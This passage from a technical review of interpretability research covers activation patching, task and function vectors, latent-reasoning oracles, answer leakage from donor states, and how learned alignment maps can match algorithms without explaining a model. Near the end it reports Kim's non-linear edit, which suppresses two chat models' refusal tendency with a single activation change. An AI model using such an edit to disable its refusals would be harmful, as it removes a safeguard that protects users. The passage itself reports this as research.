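The one-layer replacement probably failed because the researchers made it before the layers that produce the function vectors. They edited layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the vectors came from heads in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. The natural activation at the edited layer could not yet contain those heads' output. Adding their average output there gives it to later layers several layers earlier than normal. This would also explain why subtracting the vector early removed its effect.

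Tang and colleagues' layer-by-layer swaps support this explanation for Llama, because swaps at layers this early had almost no effect in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

Steering and replacement can therefore work best at different depths. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built steering vectors from the difference between average activations with and without examples. Across six models, the vectors worked best at layers 2–8 and reached 82–98% accuracy on the past tense. Nadaf also used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. The lens produced the right answer only at about layers 28–32. On tasks where steering worked well, replacing a real activation at certain layers recovered the full effect.

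A real activation from one layer can be enough for a model to do a task when the prompt contains no examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the last-token activation from a prompt with examples and a dummy question and inserted it into a prompt that contained only a new question. At the best middle layer, the model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the examples normally gave. Without the replacement, it kept 10–20%.

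Hendel and colleagues also inserted such activations into prompts with examples of a different task. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet, an activation for capitalising letters made the model capitalise correctly 77% of the time. A correct replacement at one site can therefore still work when the rest of the prompt contains misleading examples. This result is compatible with the failures at layers 7 and 8, because Hendel and colleagues searched for the layer where the replacement worked best, while the later experiment used layers chosen for steering.

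### The information may be spread over several tokens

In some tasks the last token may be the wrong place to intervene at any layer. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, 2024) asked LLaMA-7B to infer a rule such as "answer 1 if the string has more than five characters, otherwise 0". A single example can't establish the cut-off, and the model needed more than seven examples to exceed 80% accuracy.

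Replacing the last token's activation left accuracy near the 50% expected by chance. In a prompt whose examples had random answers, inserting middle-layer activations at the answer position of every example brought accuracy close to that of the normal model. The information about the rule was apparently spread across those positions.

Results were more modest in a further set of tests. On one version of the string task, the model scored 78% with normal examples, 57% after the last-token replacement and 66% after the replacement at the answer positions. Measured from 50%, the two edits recovered about 25% and 57% of the normal gain. The answer positions worked better than the last token with one exception, although Zheng and colleagues state that they always did. The exception was a task about digits, in which an averaged last-token activation scored 62% and the answer positions 60%.

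In another task, about capital cities, one example is nearly enough. Both kinds of replacement worked there, but replacement at the answer positions worked best in earlier layers and replacement at the last token worked best in later ones. The information seems to collect first at the examples' answers and then move to the last token.

A token's activation can reveal a task without being able to transfer it to another prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on 14 simple tasks. A classifier could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but moving a token's activation into a prompt without examples usually restored the task only if the token was the colon just before an answer.

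Two counting tasks transferred poorly even when the activation came from that colon. With 32 examples, the replacement recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with the examples in place. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may not condense such a task into one token's activation, or that inserting the activation may not restart the process the task needs. Either could explain a low score for a one-site oracle.

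### Moving a computation into another prompt

In 2026, another group of researchers asked whether single attention heads carry a computation that can be moved between prompts. They used three chat models with 7–8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties such as being odd or even, the order of dates, and adding or subtracting hours.

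They began with three common kinds of evidence. They set each head's output to zero and selected the heads whose removal damaged performance on one type of question more than on the others. They checked whether a classifier could identify the task from the heads' outputs. They then put a head's normal output back at the prompt's tokens and measured how much of the damage this repaired.

Several heads passed all three tests. Restoring one head repaired all of the damage for questions about digits in Llama, and restoring another did the same for questions about dates in Mistral. These results suggest but do not establish that each head carries the requested operation.

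To test that claim, the researchers took a head's output from one prompt and inserted it into a prompt that asked for the opposite operation. If the head carried the operation, this should have made the answer for the first prompt's operation more likely. For both of these heads, the log-probability of that answer rose by only 0.001. A head involved in Llama's comparisons had repaired 95% of the damage, but transferring its output lowered the log-probability by 0.21.

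In one Qwen experiment, the researchers moved a head's output from a prompt about adding hours to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely. But it rose more, by 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, and unrelated answers in the same format also became more likely. The head's output had evidently carried over general features of the source prompt.

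In another control, the two prompts asked for different operations but had the same answer. If the edit has as much effect here as in the main test, it may be carrying the answer or its context rather than the operation. None of the attention heads tested produced a clean transfer once the researchers accounted for these controls.

The negative result is limited because the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. The transfers also changed only individual heads or small groups of heads, far short of a complete cut. Other heads, the feed-forward networks or the residual stream may carry the operation, or it may depend on several parts together.

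A further experiment tested whether the method could detect a computation known to be present. Adding a function vector to Qwen raised success on comparison questions from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt did not specify which comparison to make. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, the same vector never changed the answer. Supplying a missing instruction was therefore much easier than overriding an existing one, which is what the transfers between heads had to do.

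A small model was trained from scratch to add and subtract in three separate runs. In one run, an edit to the residual stream switched the operation in up to 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random edit of the same size. The other two runs did not form a comparable representation at the edited site. Because the successful edit was made in the residual stream of a toy model, it doesn't establish that a similar transfer between attention heads in a large model would have been detectable.

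The researchers also tried steering Qwen on problems of the form (a ± b) × c. They found a direction from which a classifier could easily tell addition from subtraction, but pushing along it produced the other operation's answer in none of the 32 trials either way. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 11%. For one of the two switches, the push barely changed the model's scores, which makes that half of the result weaker. The researchers had no edit known to switch the operation at that site, so they could not tell whether the direction was wrong or whether no edit there would work.

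## True intermediate states supplied to models that reason in hidden vectors

The model trained on quaternions wrote out every state as text, so researchers knew which token to edit. Other models use latent reasoning, in which they produce a short series of vectors before the answer instead of written steps. A language model normally turns its last hidden vector into a token and takes that token as its next input. In latent reasoning, the vector itself becomes the next input. The model avoids generating long explanations, but it leaves no written intermediate result. Researchers have to look for the result inside the vectors and then test whether the model uses it.

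### An intermediate result in six latent vectors

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies small transformers trained with CODI, a method that turns written reasoning into latent reasoning. The same network is trained both as a teacher, which writes out the steps before answering, and as a student, which instead produces six latent vectors between an opening and a closing marker. Training pushes the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

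The task is a chain of multiplications that keeps only the remainder after division by 50. With three inputs, the model has to compute

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

answer = s₂x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate result s₂ is 22 and the answer is 39. A simple classifier could read s₂ almost perfectly from all six latent vectors, but this doesn't show that the model uses all six.

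To test that, Liang and Pan paired prompts with the same last input but different intermediate results. The inputs 5, 2 and 4, for example, give an s₂ of 11 and an answer of 45. They ran the first prompt, replaced the residual stream at one position with its value from the second, and checked whether the answer changed from 39 to 45. The test works only if the two answers differ, and prompts with different intermediate results can still have the same answer. If the last input is 10, intermediate results of 22 and 27 both lead to 21.

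The table shows the results of these swaps beside those of a second experiment, which blocked the answer token from reading all but one of the eight listed positions. The token could still read the inputs. With all eight positions blocked, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%.

| Position | Swap changes the answer | Swap gives the donor's answer | Accuracy when only this position is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
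| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Latent vector 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Latent vector 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Latent vector 3 | about half | – | 94% |
| Latent vector 4 | – | – | 80% |
| Latent vector 5 | – | 0.5% | 47% |
| Latent vector 6 | – | 0% | 28% |
| Closing marker | – | 0% | 4% |

The swaps had their largest effect at the opening marker, even though the answer token can barely use that marker by itself. The model computes its latent vectors in order, so a change at the marker can spread to all six. A swap at the fifth vector can't change the first four, so the answer token can still read the original s₂ from them. This is probably why that swap has almost no effect, even though the fifth vector alone supports 47% accuracy. The later vectors seem to hold usable copies of s₂ that the model doesn't normally need.

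Because the two prompts share their last input, the donor's answer is also the right answer for the donor's s₂ combined with the original x₃. The swap therefore can't show whether the vector carries s₂ or the finished answer. In another experiment, Liang and Pan changed x₃ in the prompt and inserted latent vectors from the unchanged run. If those vectors had carried the finished answer, the model should have given the original answer in some cases, but it never did. The vectors evidently carry the intermediate result, and the last input reaches the answer token by a separate route.

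### A different ceiling at each position

Suppose a method for finding s₂ in these vectors changes the answer to the donor's in 60% of cases. If the unedited rate is zero, the method's recovered fraction is 67% at the opening marker and 84% at the second latent vector. The ratio is useless at the fifth vector, where the real state changes the answer to the donor's in only 0.5% of cases. A method that has no effect there has not failed, since even the correct activation has almost none. If a method did change many answers at the fifth vector, researchers would have to explain why it had an effect that the real state did not.

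The ceiling also depends on how much of the model's state researchers replace. *SCIT* (2026) tested two latent reasoning models based on GPT-2, on tasks about balls, books and coins. At the sixth latent step, the researchers replaced the hidden state and part of the cache, which stores the vectors that attention reads. With a correct donor, the models gave the counterfactual answer in 96.7% and 99.3% of samples. Liang and Pan's swap at the sixth vector never produced the counterfactual answer. The two studies used different models and tasks, but replacing part of the cache probably matters because it removes information from the original run that the model could otherwise read.

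The same experiments included donors that shared only some of the relevant variables with the correct one. These donors never produced the counterfactual answer in the CODI model, and in 86.7% of samples the output was not among the candidate answers. Disrupting the model's answer at this site is therefore easy, so a method's score should count only changes that produce the intended answer.

A model may not represent the intermediate result that researchers have in mind. When Liang and Pan used chains of four or more steps, they could usually read only the last one or two results from the latent vectors. When they changed the modulus from 50 to 41, they could no longer read even those, and accuracy dropped sharply. They attribute the difference to the factors that 50 shares with many inputs. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders, so much of the earlier history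 stops mattering. Since 41 is prime, no input from 1 to 40 has this effect, and the model must track the whole chain. A donor vector from one of these longer chains would still be a genuine activation, but researchers could not assume that it carried each intermediate result.

### Oracle latents for questions about images

In models that answer questions about images, the latent vectors are supposed to represent a helpful picture, such as a close-up of part of the image. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such models with 3 or 7 billion parameters: LVR, ILVR, Monet and their own earlier model, LanteRn.

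To compute the oracle latents for LanteRn, they start with a helper image, usually a crop of the region that contains the answer. An image encoder whose weights stay fixed turns the crop into many vectors, and averaging reduces these to a small set, such as eight. LVR encodes the whole image and keeps the vectors for the relevant region. For Monet, the oracle latents are the last-layer hidden states of an earlier version of the model that sees the crop. During training, the model learns to produce latents close to these targets:

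loss = error in predicting text + γ × average distance between generated and oracle latents

Here γ sets the weight of the second term. These oracle latents are correct in the sense that they encode the right helper image in the form the model learned to predict, but they don't come from a counterfactual run of the model.

At test time, Viveiros and colleagues replaced the model's own latents with the oracle latents. They also tried uninformative replacements: zeros, random noise, latents from an unrelated image and, for the released models, no latents. The first four rows of the table give accuracy on VisCoT, a set of questions with marked image regions. The table shows only one training stage for each model that the researchers tested at two.

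| Model and task | Oracle latents | Model's own latents | Uninformative replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVR | 63% | 62% | 59–64% |
| LVR | 77% | 73% | 73–78% |
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 79% | 78% | 78–80% |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 86% | 83% | 81–85% |
| LanteRn, retrained with the region hidden | 75% | – | 59–61% |
| LanteRn, retrained on rotated shapes | 86% | 33% | 25–30% |

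On VisCoT, the oracle latents improved accuracy by at most four points, and at least one uninformative replacement always scored within a point of them or higher. LVR gained four points with the oracle latents and five with no latents. The models were apparently answering from the image and the question alone, which Viveiros and colleagues call latent bypass.

In one exception, replacing the latents of an earlier training stage of Monet with zeros lowered accuracy from 76% to 41%. Leaving the latents out gave 78%, so the zeros had disrupted the model without removing anything it needed. A researcher who tried only zeros, rather than several replacements, might have concluded that the model relied on its latents.

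Viveiros and colleagues attribute the bypass to the training data. A crop contains nothing that isn't already in the full image, so training does little to make the model use it. They trained another version of LanteRn with meaningless placeholder tokens in place of the latents, and it reached 79% accuracy, the same as LanteRn with oracle latents. When they retrained the model with the relevant region hidden in the main image, so that only the latents contained it, the model did use the latents, and replacing the oracle latents lowered accuracy by 14 to 16 points.

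Whether text models also bypass their latents seems to depend on the task. Viveiros and colleagues discuss two earlier studies. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that latent tokens had little influence on answers, at least in models trained on logic and tested on world knowledge. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that they could shorten or remove latents without hurting performance on logic problems, but that latents mattered more in mathematics. Liang and Pan's arithmetic models fit this pattern.

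### Ignoring latents or predicting them badly

The failure is different on the rotated shapes. Each problem shows a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation, and the model has to apply the same rotation to another shape and pick the result from four options. With oracle latents, the retrained LanteRn scored 86%, so it could use good latents. With its own latents, it scored 33%, compared with 25% for guessing and 34% for a version trained with placeholder tokens.

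In this experiment, the model's own latents serve as the method under test. They recover 13% of the oracle's gain when measured from the score with zeros, but only 5% when measured from the 30% that the model scored with a random helper image. With 400 test problems, a difference of three points could be chance.

Viveiros and colleagues then compared the generated latents with the oracle latents for 300 VisCoT questions. For each question, they ranked all 300 oracle latents by their cosine similarity to the generated one. The matching oracle ranked first for 0.3–3.3% of questions, compared with 0.3% by chance. Generated latents for different questions had an average similarity of 0.82–0.98, so the models were producing nearly the same vectors whatever the image. For every model except Monet, the oracle latents varied much more, with an average similarity of 0.22–0.60.

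Latents can be highly similar to one another and still be informative. The oracle latents for the rotated shapes had an average similarity of 0.90, yet they raised accuracy to 86%. Monet's oracle latents were even more alike, at 0.96. The better evidence that the generated latents for the rotated shapes were uninformative is that they matched their own oracles no more often than chance and barely improved the answers.

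Errors may build up as the model generates one latent after another, but this seems to explain only part of the problem. In LVR, the seventh latent had a similarity of 0.43 to its oracle when the model generated the whole series. When Viveiros and colleagues supplied the correct first six latents, the similarity rose only to 0.48.

The oracle therefore separates two problems that look the same from accuracy alone. If correct latents don't help, predicting latents more accurately won't help either until the model learns to use them. If correct latents help but the model's own don't, the model is producing poor latents. The released models had both problems, since they predicted latents badly and ignored even correct ones.

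The 86% may still exaggerate how well LanteRn can reason from its latents. In a sample record from the dataset, the shape to rotate is named "Y5", the correct rotation is 270 degrees, and the helper image is labeled "Y5_270". The helper image therefore seems to show the correct option. If so, the model only has to match it to one of the four options, without working out the rotation.

### Donor states that contain the answer

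The quaternion experiments included controls for donor states that already contain the next answer. This leakage is a particular risk when the donor state comes from written reasoning, because the model has already worked out the answer by the end of the text.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on school-level maths problems. Its accuracy was 84.6% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and 8.7% when it asked for only the final number. They then took the hidden state of a single token in the written reasoning and inserted it at the last token of the answer-only prompt for the same question. For 99.5% of questions, at least one such insertion produced the correct answer.

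That figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. A typical chain of reasoning had about 170 tokens, and the researchers tried about half of the model's 32 layers, so they made roughly 2,700 attempts per question. They also needed the correct answer to tell which attempts had worked. One of their examples asks how much a father spends on birthday candles for sons aged 12 and 8, and the correct answer is $12. After one patch the model output only "12", which is also the older son's age. With thousands of attempts, some correct answers are likely to be coincidences like this.

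Fixing the layer and the relative position in the chain for all questions gives a fairer figure. The best single choice, in the first quarter of the chain, gave the right answer for 80% of questions when the model had enough room to write. A state from so early in the reasoning may mainly carry an instruction to write out the steps, which the direct prompt had forbidden, and probably doesn't contain the finished answer. The question is still in the prompt, so the model can then solve the problem itself. In line with this, patches that led to full written reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for patches that led to only a number.

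As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of these patches still gave the right answer. The content of the donor state clearly matters, but random vectors can't distinguish a partial solution from an instruction to reason. States from written reasoning about a different question would be a better control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) tried this on 32 word problems. Activations from other questions also moved the model's output towards that of its written-reasoning run, though less than activations from the same question did. The sample is too small to say how much of the effect is general.

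Leakage is more likely late in the chain. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from the last quarter of the chain recovered the most answers, but only once the researchers had searched at least 50 combinations of layer and position. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a patch that succeeds under this limit must contain the final answer. This is a little too strong, since 25 tokens leave room for a short equation. But in Llama, patches from numbers outside the calculations succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 13.2% for numbers that were inputs to a calculation, and the researchers attribute the difference to how often numbers outside the calculations are the final answer.

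### Leakage through the choice of states

Knowledge of the correct answer can also enter through the way researchers select donor states. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the patching to 25 tasks. For each question, they sorted the states in the written reasoning by whether patching them produced the correct answer. They averaged each group and combined the averages into a direction:

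d = average of successful states − ½ × average of failed states

They then rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along d. Llama's average accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% with written reasoning, and the model generated only 19 tokens per question. Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 52% to 86%.

This is an oracle result, because building the direction for a question requires its correct answer. On a yes/no question whose answer is "yes", the successful states are those that made the model say "yes". Their average could push the model towards "yes" without containing any reasoning. Several results fit this explanation. On logical expressions that are either true or false, Llama needed only three tokens to answer. Rotating towards the average of the failed states reduced Llama's accuracy to 9% overall. 22 of the 25 tasks offered a fixed set of answers, so guessing among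 them would do better, at least if the model still gave a valid answer.

The clearest case is a task about judging causes, where a classifier trained to tell Qwen's successful states from its failed ones scored 0.52 on new questions. Chance is 0.5, so the successful states had no recognisable property in common. Yet directions built from them raised accuracy to 86%, compared with 55% for written reasoning. We would expect this if the labels had mainly recorded which answer each state favoured.

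Such leakage explains less on the maths problems, where Llama still wrote about 39 tokens of working and the directions only matched the accuracy of written reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas present their directions as evidence of what an edit to the direct prompt can achieve, and they acknowledge that the labels use the correct answers. When they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, Llama's accuracy stayed at 46%. Training a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone did not improve accuracy either. The 85% is therefore a ceiling for edits chosen with knowledge of the answer, and may be far above what any method could achieve without it.

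To rule out leakage, researchers can make sure the donor's final answer is wrong for the new prompt, as in the quaternion experiments. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) scores swaps this way in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) builds its reference earlier, from activations in the prompt. The researchers change one fact in the prompt, take the activation for the changed fact and insert it at the same place in the original prompt. The model then writes its whole chain of reasoning again. Since the inserted activation comes from before any of the reasoning text, it can't contain an answer the model worked out while writing. The researchers use the share of answers that change as an upper bound for edits to the reasoning steps. As a negative control, they also patch activations after the model has answered,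 when the edit should change nothing.

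## Flexible learned maps that match the oracle without explaining the model

A direction built with knowledge of the correct answers can raise accuracy without containing any reasoning. DAS also depends on the answers, because its training rewards any swap that produces the expected output. A perfect score could mean that the search found a variable the model uses, or it could mean that the search had enough freedom to get the right outputs from almost any activations.

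DAS limits this freedom by allowing only rotations of the activation. A more general method replaces the rotation with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map:

edited state = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with some coordinates taken from φ(h′))

The inverse φ⁻¹ turns the new coordinates back into an activation. If φ is a rotation, this is the ordinary subspace swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what a match would show if φ could be any invertible function.

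### Why an unrestricted map can match almost any algorithm

If the learned map can be any invertible function, a match between a network and an algorithm shows very little about how the network works. Under five assumptions, any network and any algorithm that solve the same task provably have an invertible map that makes them agree on every interchange intervention, even if the network reaches its answers in a completely different way.

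A small example shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose there are four prompts, each with its own activation at some layer. Let φ give the first prompt's activation the coordinates (1, 1), the second's (2, 2), and so on, so that either coordinate identifies the prompt. Replacing prompt 1's first coordinate with prompt 3's gives (3, 1). No prompt produces this pair, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation that is not already in use.

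The pair also identifies the base and source prompts, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. The map therefore sends (3, 1) to an unused activation that the later layers turn into that output. It does the same for the other eleven mixed pairs. The map is a lookup table, and the network only has to turn each chosen activation into an answer.

The five assumptions provide what this construction needs:

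- Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Otherwise the coordinates could not identify the prompt.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one, as with texts or digital images. Unused activations then never run out.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
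- The network solves the task. If a researcher swaps nothing, φ⁻¹ undoes φ exactly, so the map cannot correct an unedited run.

These are fairly mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the first with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The second can fail, because some models cannot produce certain tokens from any activation, but this seems rare in practice.

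The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. A lookup table that covers every pair of inputs may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see how well learned ones would work.

### Matches in untrained networks

Their first task was a version of the four-shapes problem, with a list of four numbers in place of each shape. They trained a small network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, then compared rotations with a RevNet, a neural network whose layers can be inverted exactly. With rotations, agreement with the hypothesised algorithm dropped sharply at the third layer. From this result alone, a researcher might conclude that the two "does this pair match?" variables are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later. With the RevNet, agreement was nearly perfect at every layer.

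The RevNet also reached over 80% agreement in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

Sutter and colleagues also ran an experiment with a known right answer. Let a, b and c record whether each of three pairs matches. The rule "(a and b) or (b and c)" always gives the same result as "b and (a or c)", but the two rules use different intermediate variables. They trained one network to store the first rule's variables in its second layer and another to store the second rule's, then tested both networks for both rules. The figures are approximate.

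| Rule trained into the network | Rotation, correct rule | Rotation, wrong rule | RevNet, correct rule | RevNet, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | 100% | 75% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| b and (a or c) | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% |

The rotations distinguished the rule each network used from the one it didn't. The RevNet matched both rules, so its perfect score didn't show which one the network used.

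Sutter and colleagues found the same in language models, using indirect object identification in four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet RevNet maps reached perfect agreement in untrained versions of all four. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect agreement at every checkpoint, including the earlier ones.

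These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because the score counts only edited runs, in which the map can supply answers that the network never gives by itself.

### What the controls exclude

Testing on new inputs helps guard against a lookup table, but how well it works depends on how new the inputs are. In the four-shapes experiment, the test inputs were new random numbers, and the untrained network still scored above 80%. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on sentences with entirely new names, the RevNet no longer worked on the untrained version. It still gave perfect agreement on the trained version, where a rotation also did reasonably well.

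Testing on new names rules out a map that has memorised particular names. The test works only if the held-out cases differ from the training cases in whatever way the map exploited, which researchers may not know in advance. Holding out operations, as the quaternion experiments did by changing the next move, is a stricter test. A map trained with one later calculation should also work with another if it has found a variable that both use. This test relies on the assumption that the model uses the same representation for both calculations, so a real variable that serves only one of them would fail.

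The new-names result also shows the value of an untrained network as a control. If the same search succeeds when the weights are random, its success in the trained model is not evidence that the model learned anything. Makelov and colleagues used a random feed-forward layer as this kind of control for the direction they found in GPT-2. But the comparison assumes that the two networks are equally easy to align. In the Pythia experiment, the two small models were harder to align after training than before, perhaps because their activations had come to point in similar directions. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one would therefore give a misleading measure of what the model had learned. Equal scores are also inconclusive, because the trained network might use the variable even if the map could have imitated it without that.

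Restricting the map to rotations rules out the lookup table in the proof, which needs a function that can treat every pair of inputs separately. The restriction assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace. In the largest Pythia model, agreement under rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, which gives this assumption some support. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to read this as evidence for linear representations but can't justify the inference formally. Agreement under rotations was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so rotations may supply part of the answer too.

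Linear maps still have a lot of freedom. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space means setting k(d − k) numbers, or 65,280 for a 16-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. The subspace illusion arose from a linear swap, and *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also connect causally unrelated features so that they imitate the hypothesised variable. In one of its tasks, a map that combines a rotation with a further linear step can make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. Rotations alone carry less of this risk, but they fail to recover meaningful representations in tasks that need a more expressive map.

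The remaining option is to allow non-linear maps but limit their capacity. Sutter and colleagues found that agreement generally rose with the RevNet's size and with the number of coordinates it could swap. Agreement also depended on the amount of training data. One hypothesis in the four-shapes task was that the network copies the first list of numbers into a separate variable and computes the answer from it. With 1.28 million training examples, the RevNet never exceeded 55% agreement, even on those examples. With 1,000, it exceeded 99% on its training examples, because there were few enough for it to fit each one individually.

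The activations still contained the information about the first list, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations. But the closest activations at the third layer were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.085 for the closest inputs, so a small map would have trouble separating them. The theorem's map may well exist here but be too complicated for this RevNet to learn.

A capacity limit excludes maps that need to treat many cases individually. Researchers who set such a limit assume that the model's own encoding is simpler than these maps, and nobody has a principled way to choose the limit. Researchers faced the same problem with classifier probes. To address it, they tested whether a probe could learn arbitrary labels, plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help. Sutter and colleagues consider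 the debate over probes unresolved.

Plotting agreement against the map's capacity, for both trained and untrained networks, is still more informative than a single score. In the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer RevNet succeeded throughout training. One- and two-layer versions reached perfect agreement only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Results from the simpler maps showed a change during training that results from the eight-layer map did not.

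### The case for non-linear maps

Rotations are a safe choice only if the model's variables are linear. Suppose a model stores one variable as an activation's length and another as its direction. The base activation is (3, 4), with length 5, and the source is (0, 10), with length 10. Giving the base the source's length should produce (6, 8). Swapping the first coordinate gives (0, 4), and swapping the second gives (3, 10). Swapping the component along the base's own direction gives (4.8, 6.4), whose length is 8 instead of 10. No swap along a single direction gives (6, 8), but a map to polar coordinates, which describe a point by its length and angle, separates the two variables exactly.

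A curved pattern does not always require a non-linear map. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so swapping both coordinates in that plane can change the day without a non-linear map. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) therefore counts such circles as multi-dimensional linear features. It reports clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, but no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly.

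In *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, Kim (2026) claims to have found one. The method trains an invertible neural network by interchange interventions and swaps a single coordinate of its output. The variable need not correspond to a particular word in the answer, because the training loss rewards edits that move later activations towards their averages for the wanted behaviour. The loss uses sites where those activations already distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

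The test measured whether an edit could change two chat models' tendency to refuse requests, scored from 0 to 1. The table compares the non-linear map with a linear map trained for the same objective.

| Map | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| Non-linear | 0.813 | 0.760 |

The gap is large, and the test and training prompts came from different collections, so the map had not simply memorised its examples. Directly shifting the later activations along the directions used in the loss also did worse, scoring 0.689 and 0.415. The non-linear edit worked best at middle layers and was largely ineffective at early ones. Kim takes this as a sign that the map is not powerful enough to find an effective edit at every layer, and that it captures a non-linear feature in the middle layers.

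There is therefore good evidence that non-linear maps can be more effective, but weaker evidence that the models themselves use a non-linear variable. A flexible map might also work best in middle layers because edits there influence the behaviour most. Kim's main experiments do not include an untrained network or a behaviour that the model does not represent, either of which would help show how much the map can create by itself.

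Older linear methods also reached comparable scores, but they edited hundreds of sites or more, while Kim's non-linear method edits one. Kim reports that the non-linear edit is more than a hundred times smaller in total and argues that it captures the feature more precisely. Most of that difference in size can come from the number of sites. In Llama, one linear method made 572 edits with a total size of 1,816, or about 3.2 each, and the single non-linear edit had a size of 3.5.

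### Average effects and individual inputs

Even when an edit passes the controls, the claim it supports depends on what researchers measured. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a claim interventional if it describes how an edit changes the output on average over a set of prompts, and counterfactual if it describes what the output would have been for a particular prompt if an activation had been different.

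Suppose an edit raises accuracy on 100 prompts from 40% to 60%. It may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 50 and spoiled 30. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the chance that the edit helped on a given prompt is 20% in the first and 50% in the second. A recovered fraction computed from two accuracies does not distinguish these cases. Agreement with the counterfactual run is more informative because it is measured prompt by prompt.

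Joshi and colleagues also argue that a successful replacement shows that an edit is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the edited component is necessary for it. For example, a network might output 1 if either of two internal variables is 1. In the base run both are 0, and in the counterfactual run both are 1. Copying one variable's counterfactual value into the base run changes the output to 1, which recovers the whole effect. But setting that variable to 0 in the counterfactual run leaves the output at 1, because the other variable is still 1. Testing both directions, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends, would reveal that the other variable can also produce the output.

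Researchers can answer some counterfactual questions about a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with a specified activation changed and any random choices held fixed. Joshi and colleagues accept that the result holds for that run, though it may not carry over to other inputs. Questions about concepts are harder. To find out whether a model would have given a review four stars if it had represented the food as good, researchers need to know which activation represents good food with everything else unchanged. A flexible map can supply an activation that leads to four stars, but this doesn't show that the activation represents good food.

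In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported, often because of verbs such as "encodes" or "mediates". These verbs may just be conventional in the field, so the claims are possible mismatches rather than false findings.

### What it would take to identify a model's variables

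A claim that a method has found the model's own variables needs more than a successful edit. The variables must be identifiable, which means that every explanation consistent with the evidence agrees on them. A DAS subspace shows how this can fail. If the rows of W are its directions, the swap uses P = WᵀW. Rotating the directions within the subspace replaces W with RW, where R is the rotation, and

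(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

Swapping the whole subspace produces exactly the same edit whichever axes are used to describe it, so the experiment can at best identify the subspace. No result from it can show that a single axis has a meaning of its own.

Autoencoders have a similar problem, since different sets of features can reconstruct the activations equally well. Sparsity penalties exclude many of the alternatives, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still do about equally well.

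Further progress requires either data in which the variables change separately or justified assumptions about how the model combines them. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, a method can recover only their combination. With enough independent variation, some methods are proven to recover the individual variables, except for their order and scale, provided the model's activations satisfy the proof's assumptions.

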